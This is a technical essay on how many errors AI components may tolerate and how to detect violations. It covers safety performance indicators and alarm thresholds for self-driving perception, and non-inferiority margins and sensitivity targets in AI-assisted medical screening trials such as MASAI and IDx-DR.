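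An SPI can show that a claim is false, but the absence of a violation does not prove the claim true. For example, a car may never have encountered the kind of sign that its detector cannot recognise. A large safety case also contains too many claims to give each its own SPI. Ratiu and colleagues therefore list eleven objections to their own argument and propose eight "meta-SPIs" that would reveal whether the objections apply. One is triggered if an accident happens without any lower-level SPI being violated, which means that the leading indicators missed something. Another is triggered if an SPI is violated again before engineers have finished analysing its earlier violations.

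The first of these meta-SPIs is a lagging indicator, since it can only be measured after an accident. The second is more useful for prevention. Ratiu and colleagues describe the pattern as initial work and have not yet tested the meta-SPIs in practice, so the pattern works best as a checklist of what a manufacturer needs to have in place.

### When to raise an alarm

If a claim allows one missed sign in 5,000 encounters, a component exactly at this limit will miss one sign in 5,000 on average. By chance, it will sometimes miss two or three. If the encounters are independent, the probability of at least three misses is

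1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 0.08.

The terms in brackets stand for no misses, one miss and two misses. The next table gives the probability of an alarm at different thresholds for a component at the limit and for one that misses signs five times as often.

| Misses in 5,000 encounters that trigger an alarm | Alarm although the rate is at the limit | Alarm if the rate is five times the limit |
|---|---|---|
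| 1 or more | 63% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 73% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 56% |

An alarm triggered after three misses detects most bad components but is often false. An alarm triggered after five is rarely false but fails to detect almost half of the bad components in the first 5,000 encounters.

False alarms add up when the manufacturer repeats the check. A fleet that encounters 50,000 signs a day completes ten such checks daily. With a component exactly at the limit, the threshold of three would produce a false alarm on most days, and the threshold of five would produce about one a month. A manufacturer can use both thresholds: three misses could prompt an engineer to look at the recordings, which takes little effort, and five could lead to restrictions on the function.

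Counting misses over a longer period makes smaller changes in the miss rate easier to detect. If the miss rate doubles, an alarm set at five misses in 5,000 encounters has only a 5% chance of going off. An alarm set at 20 misses in 50,000 encounters gives false alarms about as often, but has a 53% chance of detecting the doubling. However, a sudden, severe fault could cause many misses before the count is complete, unless the alarm goes off as soon as the total reaches 20.

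The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method doesn't need a fixed period. Each miss raises a running total, and each correct detection lowers it slightly, though never below zero, so misses close together trigger an alarm quickly while an occasional isolated miss does not. To distinguish a miss rate of one in 5,000 from one in 1,000, each miss adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and each detection subtracts 0.0008, so about 2,000 detections cancel one miss. With an alarm level of 4.5, three misses trigger an alarm if no more than about 410 detections lie between the first and the last. For four misses the limit is about 2,400 detections, and for five it is about 4,400.

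CUSUM works best if engineers know what a fault will look like. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies it to errors in predicting how vehicles will move. With a similar average time between false alarms, the version given the most information about the errors before and after a change needed three samples to detect it, and the simplest version needed eight.

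Large isolated errors can also distort the total. *CUSP* (2026) reports that, in tests of hazard alarms for off-road driving, a few large false outputs kept the total above the alarm level for many images. The resulting false alarms used up much of the permitted number, so the system detected fewer real hazards. Limiting how much any one result can add to the total reduces this problem.

Aviation authorities often base thresholds on past values instead. *Alert levels calculation*, from the UN's civil aviation agency ICAO, sets alert levels at one, two and three standard deviations above the average accident rate of the preceding period. For yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. This detects deterioration, but an operator whose accident rate has always been too high might never get an alert. An SPI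 for an AI component should therefore take its threshold from the claim, although a comparison with past values is also useful.

Some SPIs have a threshold of zero because the safety case includes a claim that something never happens, for example that a motorway system never switches on in a town. Such a claim has no error budget, so a single occurrence refutes it and shows that the engineers have misunderstood something.

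A very small budget can have nearly the same effect. Koopman and Kane consider a limit of one incident per 100 million km, and point out that one incident does not necessarily refute the claim, because it may be the one the budget allows. Whether it does depends on how far the fleet has driven. After 100 million km, at least one incident is more likely than not, even if the claim is true. After 1 million km, the probability is only 1%, so the manufacturer should treat the first incident as a probable violation.

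### How to find misses without knowing the right answer

A car cannot directly count the objects it fails to detect. Yatbaz and colleagues call these misses silent failures, because the planner gets no indication that an object is missing. In tests, people label the recordings, but a fleet produces far too many to label by hand. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) puts the sensor data from one research project at about 33 gigabytes per kilometre per vehicle. Manufacturers therefore need automatic ways to find the parts of the recordings worth examining.

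Koopman suggests using the vote among redundant sensors to detect sensor failures. If two sensors detect an object and the third does not, the car behaves safely, and the software can record the third sensor's probable miss. In BMW's pedestrian example, exactly one sensor fails in about 0.6% of encounters. If the sensors fail independently, this is about 500 times as often as the vote fails. The manufacturer therefore learns that a sensor has become worse much sooner than it would from failures of the vote.

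Counting disagreements between sensors does not reveal objects that every sensor misses, and these are the most dangerous. Cao and colleagues found that camera and lidar often miss the same distant objects, so a manufacturer who counted only disagreements would greatly underestimate the camera's miss rate at long range.

Statistical models can partly correct for this by estimating the sensor reliabilities that best explain how often each combination of sensors reports an object. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tests such a model on real data from five sensors with overlapping views. The estimates had the same order of magnitude as values from labelled data but did not match them exactly. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023)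 came close to the true reliabilities on Waymo recordings, but their results changed with the method's settings. Estimates this uncertain can reveal a tenfold increase in misses but cannot show whether a sensor is just above or just below its limit.

Late or interrupted detections can also reveal errors. If the car first detects a sign at 20 m, software can check the recording to see whether the sign was already visible at 80 m. If a car ahead disappears from the detections for half a second and then returns to the same place, the detector has probably missed it in between. *Failing to Learn* (2017) uses such cues to find missed cars in unlabelled video. For one detector, it flagged 6,272 probable errors in overcast weather and 5,798 in sunshine, from about the same number of images. It also mapped where they occurred, which can reveal a difficult intersection. The method needs at least one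 detection of an object, so it misses objects that the detector never recognises.

A slower, more powerful system can analyse the recordings afterwards. Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, compares what its cars detected on the road with the output of an offline labelling system and uses the missed objects for training. The offline system can use images from later in the drive, when an object was closer. It may still miss some of the same objects as the detector in the car, especially if both learned from similar data.

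For traffic signs, the car can compare its detections with a map. If the map shows a stop sign and the detector reports none, the detector may have missed it, or someone may have removed the sign. *Trust, but Verify* (2022), which presents a dataset of real changes to mapped roads, describes the comparison as difficult even for people. Outdated maps can distort a strict SPI. If one mapped sign in 1,000 no longer exists, the car will appear to miss signs at five times the limit of one in 5,000, even if it misses none. Checking whether other cars detected the sign does not resolve the ambiguity, because they all run the same detector, so someone has to look at the images.

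Because these methods find only some of the misses, engineers have to adjust the alarm threshold. If the methods find half, a component at the limit averages 0.5 recorded misses in 5,000 encounters. The probability of recording three or more is then 1.4% instead of 8%, so three recorded misses are much stronger evidence of a problem. The share that the methods find can also fall without anyone noticing, for instance in fog, when camera and lidar both miss more objects. Occasional manual checks of randomly chosen recordings help measure this share.

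### Updating confidence at runtime

Most SPIs give a yes-or-no result. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) instead uses them to continuously adjust how strongly engineers should believe a claim. Herd and colleagues tested the method with a traffic cone detector in a driving simulator.

Before the simulated drives, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. During a drive, the monitor checks every image and counts it as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten images, the monitor uses subjective logic to convert the number of violations into values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Ten images without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten are violations, belief falls to 0.58 and disbelief rises to 0.25.

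The method then combines this result with the existing belief in the claim about the detector. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add a penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief whenever violations occur. Without the penalty, the new images would simply be added to the old count, and ten violations in a row would lower the estimated success rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%, because the 2,440 earlier results would outweigh them. In the simulation, belief in the claim dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then recovered slowly. In a drive without violations, belief increased steadily.

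The penalty makes the method react quickly, but the result is no longer an estimate of the error rate. The method penalizes every violation of the threshold, even if the detector violates it exactly as often as the safety case allows. Engineers can use the falling belief as a warning but should not use it in a risk calculation. To prevent overreactions, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only if the drop lasts for a minimum period or number of observations.

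The method also treats each group of ten images as independent of the next, although both may show the same cones, so uncertainty shrinks too fast. The monitor needs the true positions of the cones, which are easy to get in a simulator. In a real car, it would have to rely on one of the incomplete methods for finding misses.

### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* updates its estimates at runtime too, but keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each situation, such as a rainy night. The component can first run in shadow mode, processing real sensor data without influencing the car.

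Counting misses separately for each situation makes concentrated errors easier to notice. If a component misses one in 5,000 encounters on average, which is the limit, it has a 26% chance of at least two misses in 5,000 encounters. But if both misses happened in fog, only 100 of the encounters were foggy, and the same limit applies there, the chance of at least two misses in fog is about 0.02%. Engineers should choose the situations before seeing the misses, because they will find a chance cluster if they search through enough situations.

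The car may not be able to determine with certainty which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% probability of rain and a 20% probability of dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. *CUBICS* combines the estimates for all situations into an overall result, weighting each by how often the situation occurs.

A simulation covered eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, each with a known failure rate. The estimates started without any data, and after 5,000 operations they were close to the true rates in all eight. Estimates for rare situations remained less certain, as they should. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, including the assumption that the car always identifies its situation correctly.

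The second test used labelled driving images, not data from operation. The overall share of people detected was the same as in a simple count, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large, at 0.17%, because some situations had so little data. This uncertainty would be too large to show that a component meets a limit of one miss in 5,000, or 0.02%.

Errors in recognising the situation can do more damage. The images showed only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, compared with 4,242 on clear days. If the car wrongly recorded 1% of the clear-day cases as foggy, the foggy group would gain about 42 people and its apparent detection rate would rise from 23% to 50%. Fractional counting does not prevent this, because assigning a 1% probability of fog to every clear-day case adds the same 42. When *CUBICS* moved data between situations in this way, the estimate for fog also became too optimistic. Rare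 situations, where engineers most need a separate estimate, are the most sensitive to such mistakes.

*CUBICS* also gives old data the same weight as new data, so it can be slow to show a change in the error rate. For instance, a detector might miss two signs in its first 10,000 encounters and then, after its camera becomes dirty, two in the next 1,000. The combined rate is one in 2,750, although the current rate is about one in 500. An alarm based on recent encounters would reveal the change sooner. *CUBICS* is better suited to finding lasting weaknesses and deciding where a function should be available.

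### What happens after a violation

A car does not always need to react immediately to an SPI violation. Koopman and Kane distinguish SPIs from safety monitors, which can stop a vehicle on the spot. Many SPI violations become visible only in data from the whole fleet.

Aslam and colleagues built a system that monitors AI models in the vehicle and records data for later analysis. Several models detect objects in parallel. If one deviates from the others by more than a limit derived from the hazard analysis, the vehicle ignores that model and records the sensor data. If an object looks unlike anything in the training data, the vehicle switches to a simpler, non-AI detector that recognises objects by their shape. It can also make an emergency stop or alert a remote operator. The recordings help engineers find weaknesses, but they contain only cases that a monitor detected. If all the models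 miss the same familiar object, the system records nothing.

Ratiu and colleagues list fleet-level responses ranging from lowering speeds to blocking certain areas and, in extreme cases, taking the whole fleet out of service. If the problem amounts to a defect, a recall may follow.

Werling and colleagues describe such a process at BMW. A team works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the fleet. These manoeuvres bring a car to a safe state when normal automated driving cannot continue, but frequent ones can be dangerous in themselves because other drivers do not expect a car to stop on a motorway. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a section of road, BMW must immediately shut the system down there under criteria set in advance. In March 2025, Werling and colleagues reported that the system was operating within expected norms, but gave no figures.

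Deactivating the system on one section of road is quick and leaves it available elsewhere. If four of five missed signs were at one intersection, blocking it would leave one miss in the remaining encounters, an apparently acceptable rate. That rate will tend to understate the true rate because engineers chose the intersection for its misses. The cause may also exist elsewhere. If low sun caused the misses, other intersections will have the same problem at another time of day. The manufacturer needs new data from the remaining roads to find out whether the restriction is enough.

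After a software update, data from the old version may not apply to the new one. UL 4600 therefore requires manufacturers to record which version each SPI measurement belongs to. Testing the new version against a limit of one missed sign in 5,000 requires 15,000 encounters without a miss. A fleet that encounters 50,000 signs a day could provide these within hours, if the manufacturer can find misses reliably.

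In BMW's scenario of a partially blocked lane, a fleet of 250,000 cars would encounter enough blocked lanes in two days to check each sensor's failure rate in the new version. Checking the whole system's failure rate would still take about three years.

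## Tolerated misses in medical screening

Doctors screen people who have no symptoms for disease. A carmaker can start from an accepted injury rate and divide it among hazards, but medical screening has no comparable rate because the harm comes from the disease, which nobody would find early without screening. Researchers therefore set limits for AI by comparing it with clinicians, much as carmakers compare their systems with human drivers, and by weighing missed disease against false alarms.

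### What a passing detector still misses

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A test with 85% sensitivity misses 15% of cases, and one with 82.5% specificity raises a false alarm for 17.5% of people without the disease.

Those were the targets for IDx-DR, the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the manufacturer-funded trial that supported the authorisation.

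Suppose a clinic uses such a detector on 10,000 people with diabetes, 1,200 of whom have disease serious enough to need a specialist.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum that the trial had to show | 75% | 77.5% | 300 | 1,980 |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% | 180 | 1,540 |
| Trial result | 87.2% | 90.7% | 154 | 818 |

A detector exactly on target would wrongly reassure 180 people, and about 60% of its referrals would be unnecessary.

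Developers can trade missed cases against unnecessary referrals by changing the threshold score at which the detector reports disease. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 85% to 90% but reduces specificity from 90% to 80%. In the same population, the detector finds 60 more cases and refers 880 more healthy people, or about 15 for each additional case. The change is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 15 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The best threshold also depends on how common the disease is. If only 100 of the 10,000 people had it, the same change would lead to about 200 unnecessary referrals per additional case.

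Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the safety criterion because nobody examines the people the detector wrongly clears, whereas a specialist examines everyone it refers before any treatment begins.

### Preset targets for diabetic eye disease

In 2017, staff at ten American primary care practices photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had the eye disease that the AI detector was screening for. The detector found 173 of these cases and missed 25.

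The target sensitivity was 85%, but to succeed, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. By a simple binomial calculation, the detector could have missed 37 of the 198 cases and still passed. The measured sensitivity exceeded 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial does not establish that the true value is above the target.

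The misses were mostly less severe cases. The detector found all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease and 37 of the 38 whose sight was at risk according to the photographs. When the reading centre also used scans that measure swelling of the retina, it identified 51 people whose sight was at risk, of whom the detector had found 47. In earlier studies using the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The detector probably does better, although the trial did not compare it with such examinations.

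An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower result in clinics partly to photographs taken by staff with four hours of training and partly to a stricter reference standard. The reading centre's images covered more than twice as much of the retina, so its experts could see damage outside the area shown in the detector's images.

The detector classified the images of another 33 participants as too poor to assess. Ten of these participants had the disease. If they counted as misses, sensitivity would be about 83%. However, the clinic knows these patients have no result and can refer them, whereas it has no reason to refer someone the detector has cleared.

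Current US regulations set no minimum sensitivity or specificity for such devices. *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires manufacturers to measure both, along with the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. Manufacturers must also give confidence intervals, test how results vary with the operator and the camera, and justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent.

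Targets vary between products. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes AEYE-DS, a newer detector that the FDA has cleared. Its goals were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and it reached 93% and 91% in the manufacturer's main study. About 99% of its negative results were correct, but only 60% of its positive results were, because just 12% of participants had the disease. In two studies with a handheld camera, sensitivity was 92–93%, but the confidence intervals extended down to 79% and 80%, below the goal.

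The FDA published its general guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), as a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Fixed targets are harder to apply to generative AI, which can accept open-ended questions and give different answers to similar ones. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA proposal to assess such devices somewhat like doctors, first with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour and then in realistic clinical conditions. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*.

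### The 20% margin in the MASAI trial

Researchers can also compare AI directly with current practice in a non-inferiority trial. They set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is how much worse than current practice the AI may perform. The AI passes if the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse than the margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small trial can easily fail to detect a large difference.

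The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used this approach for breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists always made the final decision, so the trial tested the whole procedure rather than the AI component alone.

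The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate could be at most 20% higher in the AI-supported group than in the control group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they chose this margin by considering interval cancers together with the radiologists' workload.

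Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. The final result on interval cancers followed in January 2026, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Converted to 10,000 women in each group, the results are:

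| Per 10,000 women | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 64 | 50 |
| Interval cancers | 15 | 18 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 146 | 145 |
| Readings by radiologists | 11,500 | 20,700 |

The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The AI-supported procedure passed because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) is below 1.20. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), calls the 12% reduction in interval cancers clinically relevant. The reduction may be real, but the confidence interval also includes no reduction and an increase of up to 18%.

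One missed cancer does not make such a trial fail, because the requirement applies to the difference between two rates. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the control group. One more in the AI-supported group would have raised the ratio of the rates from 0.88 to 0.89, and the procedure would still have passed.

It passed only narrowly, however. By the usual formula for such intervals, 84 interval cancers in the AI-supported group would have pushed the upper end just above 1.20. With 93 in each group, the upper end would have been about 1.33. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of 100,000 women could not then have ruled out a 20% increase.

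### Interval cancers as a safety indicator

When radiologists read a woman's mammogram as normal, nobody checks immediately whether they were right. A missed cancer becomes apparent only later, often because it causes symptoms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so their rate is a closer measure of the harm that screening should prevent.

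Sensitivity, the share of all recorded cancers that screening found, is less suitable for this purpose because finding a harmless cancer increases it without reducing the interval cancer rate. In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. But the AI-supported group had 420 recorded cancers and the control group 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early cancers, which makes it less likely that harmless ones explain most of the difference.

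Waiting two years to count interval cancers would have been too slow to protect the women in the trial. Lång and colleagues therefore planned an earlier check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for double reading. They also monitored how many women radiologists recalled for further tests, since a drop could mean the radiologists were finding fewer cancers.

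An interval cancer does not always mean that someone made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases they saw no sign of cancer even in retrospect, and in 31% a radiologist had potentially missed the cancer.

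If 31% of interval cancers are avoidable misses and the rest stay constant, a 20% increase in interval cancers means about 65% more avoidable misses, so the 20% margin is more lenient than it looks. The interval cancer rate is still a fair basis for comparison, because random assignment should give both groups a similar number of unavoidable cases, but the rate is not very sensitive to reading errors.

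The choice of indicator also matters after a software update, because counting only the cancers that radiologists already find can overstate the improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but for interval cancers it stayed at about 45%.

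### Accepting the harm in current practice

An AI system that matches current screening practice can still miss many cancers. Double reading in MASAI found only about three-quarters of the recorded cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites similar German figures of 70–72%. A non-inferiority margin allows a new method to miss even more. If hospitals adopted three new methods in succession, each with 20% more interval cancers than the one before, the interval cancer rate would rise by 73%.

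The margin also implies a trade-off between radiologists' time and interval cancers. For every 10,000 women, a 20% increase over the control group's rate means about 3.5 additional interval cancers, while the AI-supported procedure saves about 9,200 readings. That is roughly 2,600 readings saved for each additional interval cancer, or 52 hours of work at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. They name the trade-off but do not explain why it led them to choose 20% rather than 10%. Such gaps are common. A review of 114 publicly funded British trials found that most reported their margins but gave too little statistical justification, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Review Highlights Gaps in Publicly Funded Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*.

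One reply is that current practice is only a minimum. Researchers can compare every new method with the original standard, so that small losses do not accumulate, and can add a fixed lower limit. That limit must be strict enough to prevent large losses. MASAI's limit of three cancers detected per 1,000 women was useful for stopping a dangerous trial, but it would have allowed a 40% drop from the usual rate of five per 1,000.

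Another reply is that the alternative to AI is often no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In the earlier example with 1,200 cases, specialists who saw half of the cases and detected 73% of those would find 438. A detector with a sensitivity of 75% would find 900 if everyone were screened with it. So far, this benefit is mostly hypothetical. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for a competing manufacturer, report that the first two autonomous systems accounted for less than 0.1% of American screenings several years after their approval.

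Some doctors think that non-inferiority is too demanding. Buyse, De Backer and colleagues (2024) argue that the large, expensive trials it requires have held back cheaper and less toxic ways of giving approved treatments. This is a good reason to accept a wider margin when patients gain something, such as fewer side effects, but a weaker one when the hospital saves time and the patient bears the additional risk.

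### Subgroups with higher miss rates

An average can also hide a group for whom the test works poorly. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in MASAI, sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI-supported screening and 60% with double reading. AI-supported screening still missed a larger share of cancers in this group than among women overall. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the results differed between ethnic groups.

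Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on the sensitivity of the eye disease detector. This is weak evidence for small groups. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, and at the average rate only about three of them would have had the disease. The exclusions also matter, because Black participants made up 28% of the people in the analysis but 47% of the 73 people without complete results. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the two sets, but chance alone would rarely make these two shares differ by so much.

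Regulators could require a minimum sensitivity for each important group, but the trials would have to be much larger. Testing the 75% minimum takes 149 people with the disease, by the original sample-size calculation. If 12% of participants have the disease, as in the main AEYE-DS study, each group would need about 1,200 participants. For smaller groups, manufacturers could keep collecting results after release, if specialists also examine some of the people the detector clears.

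## When a single error does violate the requirement

A single error can violate the requirement if the requirement allows no errors, if the error is certain to recur, or if it disproves an assumption engineers used to calculate the permitted rate. By contrast, one more missed cancer would not have changed the outcome of the Swedish breast screening trial, and one missed stop sign is little evidence against a detector that is allowed to miss one in 5,000.

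### Absolute requirements for simple monitors

Engineers can sometimes avoid giving an AI component a strict requirement by adding a simple program without AI, called a monitor or safety cage, that blocks the component's dangerous outputs. The monitor has to work every time, but the AI component may then be wrong at some rate because the monitor stops its errors from doing serious harm. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a study from the Swedish research institute RISE, applies this pattern to a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery.

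If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a battery that is already full. Overcharging heats the battery and, in extreme cases, can cause thermal runaway, in which the heat sets off reactions that release more heat. The monitor in the RISE design reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can suppress the network's estimate before this happens.

Suppose the monitor must stop charging whenever a cell exceeds 4.2 volts. The network may be a few percentage points off, as long as it stays within its permitted error rate. But if the monitor lets charging continue at 4.3 volts even once, it has violated its requirement. It only has to compare a number with a limit, so a wrong answer means the program contains a mistake, which a programmer can find and fix.

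Even this requirement is absolute only for the design, because the chip that runs the monitor can break. ISO 26262 sets a permitted rate for such failures, which Werling and colleagues give as 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware at ASIL D, the strictest level.

The steering limiter in their lane-keeping assistant works the same way. It has to meet ASIL D, which it can do without a camera. The pattern is much harder to apply to a pedestrian detector. Checking a voltage or a steering force is simple, but a monitor that checked for missed pedestrians would have to detect pedestrians itself.

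A single component can have one requirement that tolerates occasional errors and another that a single error violates. Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements for the perception component that decides whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. It may make at most one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80 "at any instant", the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. The component produces at least 180,000 scores in ten hours. It can make one false classification in that time and stay within the limit, but if even a single score of 0.79 does not trigger the request, the safe-state requirement is violated.

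This absolute rule applies only to the component's confidence score and doesn't cover whether the road is actually suitable. If the component is 95% confident that an unsuitable road is suitable, the driver lets go of the wheel there and the car still complies with the rule.

The RISE researchers describe the same limit for monitors in general. Unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the AI component, some of the safety requirements still apply to the component itself. When they went through the typical failures of a sensor, they could assign only some of the countermeasures to the monitor. The network's developers still have to deal with other failures, such as an estimate that gets stuck at a plausible value.

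A small gap in the monitor's coverage can matter in a large fleet. Suppose the network's estimate is dangerously low in one charging session out of 1,000, and 100,000 cars each charge 200 times a year. That makes 20,000 dangerous estimates a year. If the monitor misses only one kind of dangerous estimate, and that kind makes up 1% of the total, 200 a year go undetected.

The researchers also tested how faulty inputs affect a publicly available network that estimates the charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits. In each experiment, the researchers held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge, as a broken circuit might, and compared the network's estimates with the original ones. They tested both values for 62 bits of each input, a total of 372 combinations.

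Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate, and faults in the temperature caused the smallest. Yet when the researchers held bits at 0, the temperature readings were the most distorted of the three inputs. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the size of an input error how wrong the estimate will be.

Some faults had no effect for much of the discharge. With one bit of the voltage reading stuck at 1, the estimates remained correct until the charge fell to about 44%, because the bit should have been 1 until then. Below that level, the fault would turn a reading of 0.4, on the network's scale from 0 to 1, into 1.6. A test on a battery more than half full would have missed the fault.

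These experiments tested the network but not the monitor, whose effectiveness the researchers leave to future work. They also used only discharging data, although the researchers expect similar results for charging, when the worst hazard arises. The monitor reads voltage and temperature, which are also two of the network's three inputs. If both use the same voltage sensor, a stuck sensor can mislead them both. An absolute requirement is credible only if the monitor has its own sensor or another way to check the reading.

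### Errors that every car repeats

A fixed model gives the same answer every time it gets the same input, and every car in a fleet usually runs the same model, so one error can be a sign of many more to come.

Suppose a fleet encounters 50,000 stop signs a day and is allowed to miss one in 5,000, or ten a day. At one junction, a branch hides part of the sign, and the detector classifies the sign as an advertisement. The fleet's cars pass this junction 200 times a day. The first miss uses a tenth of the day's allowance, but unless something changes, another 199 will follow that day. The fleet will then miss at least one sign in 250, which is 20 times the limit. If the passes are spread evenly over the day, this junction alone uses up the allowance in a little over an hour.

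In a larger fleet, the average could stay within the limit even if no car ever detected this sign. A fleet that encountered two million signs a day would be allowed to miss 400, and the junction would account for only half of those misses. For people who cross the road there, the miss rate is 100%, which is 5,000 times the permitted average. A manufacturer that has set a limit only for the whole fleet has no formal violation to act on, which is a good reason to set a limit for individual locations as well.

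Engineers can find out whether an error is repeatable by checking whether the next car makes it too. If 200 cars pass the sign each day, the next one arrives after about seven minutes. Suppose that half of all misses happen at signs that the detector always misreads, and that it misses any other sign with a probability of one in 10,000. After one miss, the odds are even that the detector always misreads that sign. If the next car also misses it, the odds rise to 10,000 to 1, whereas a correct detection rules this explanation out.

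The error may still return under particular conditions. If low sun dazzles the camera for half an hour every evening, about four of the 200 cars miss the sign, and a check at noon would not reveal the problem. Engineers therefore need to compare passes at the same time of day and in similar weather. Replaying the original recording is less useful because the same software will normally repeat its mistake on the same images, even if no other car would ever record similar ones.

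### Errors that disprove an assumption

The permitted error rate depends on assumptions, and a single error can show that one of them is false even if the measured rate still looks acceptable. Some assumptions rule out an event completely, such as a motorway system switching on in a town. Others make an event so unlikely that seeing it once is strong evidence against the assumption.

In BMW's pedestrian example, if the radar, camera and lidar failed independently, all three would miss the same pedestrian in about six out of a billion encounters. The chance of this happening at least once in a million encounters is 0.6%, so if it does happen, a shared cause is a much better explanation than bad luck. Yet counting failures would not reveal that the calculation was wrong, because the vote between the sensors could fail about 11 times in those million encounters without exceeding its estimated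 failure rate.

An assumption can also prove false without any AI error. For the partially blocked lane, Werling and colleagues assume that the car detects extreme weather and then either hands over to the driver or performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, so the system is hardly ever driving when such weather coincides with a blocked lane. If a car reaches a blocked lane in a violent storm with the system still switched on, the engineers need to revise their risk estimate even if the car brakes perfectly.

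Tests may also show that a component meets its requirement only under some conditions. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers cannot ignore this just because average performance is good. According to Hawkins, they must identify when the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements, or fulfils them only in a limited part of its input space, and report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. They must also document the known weaknesses and the conditions in which these occur.

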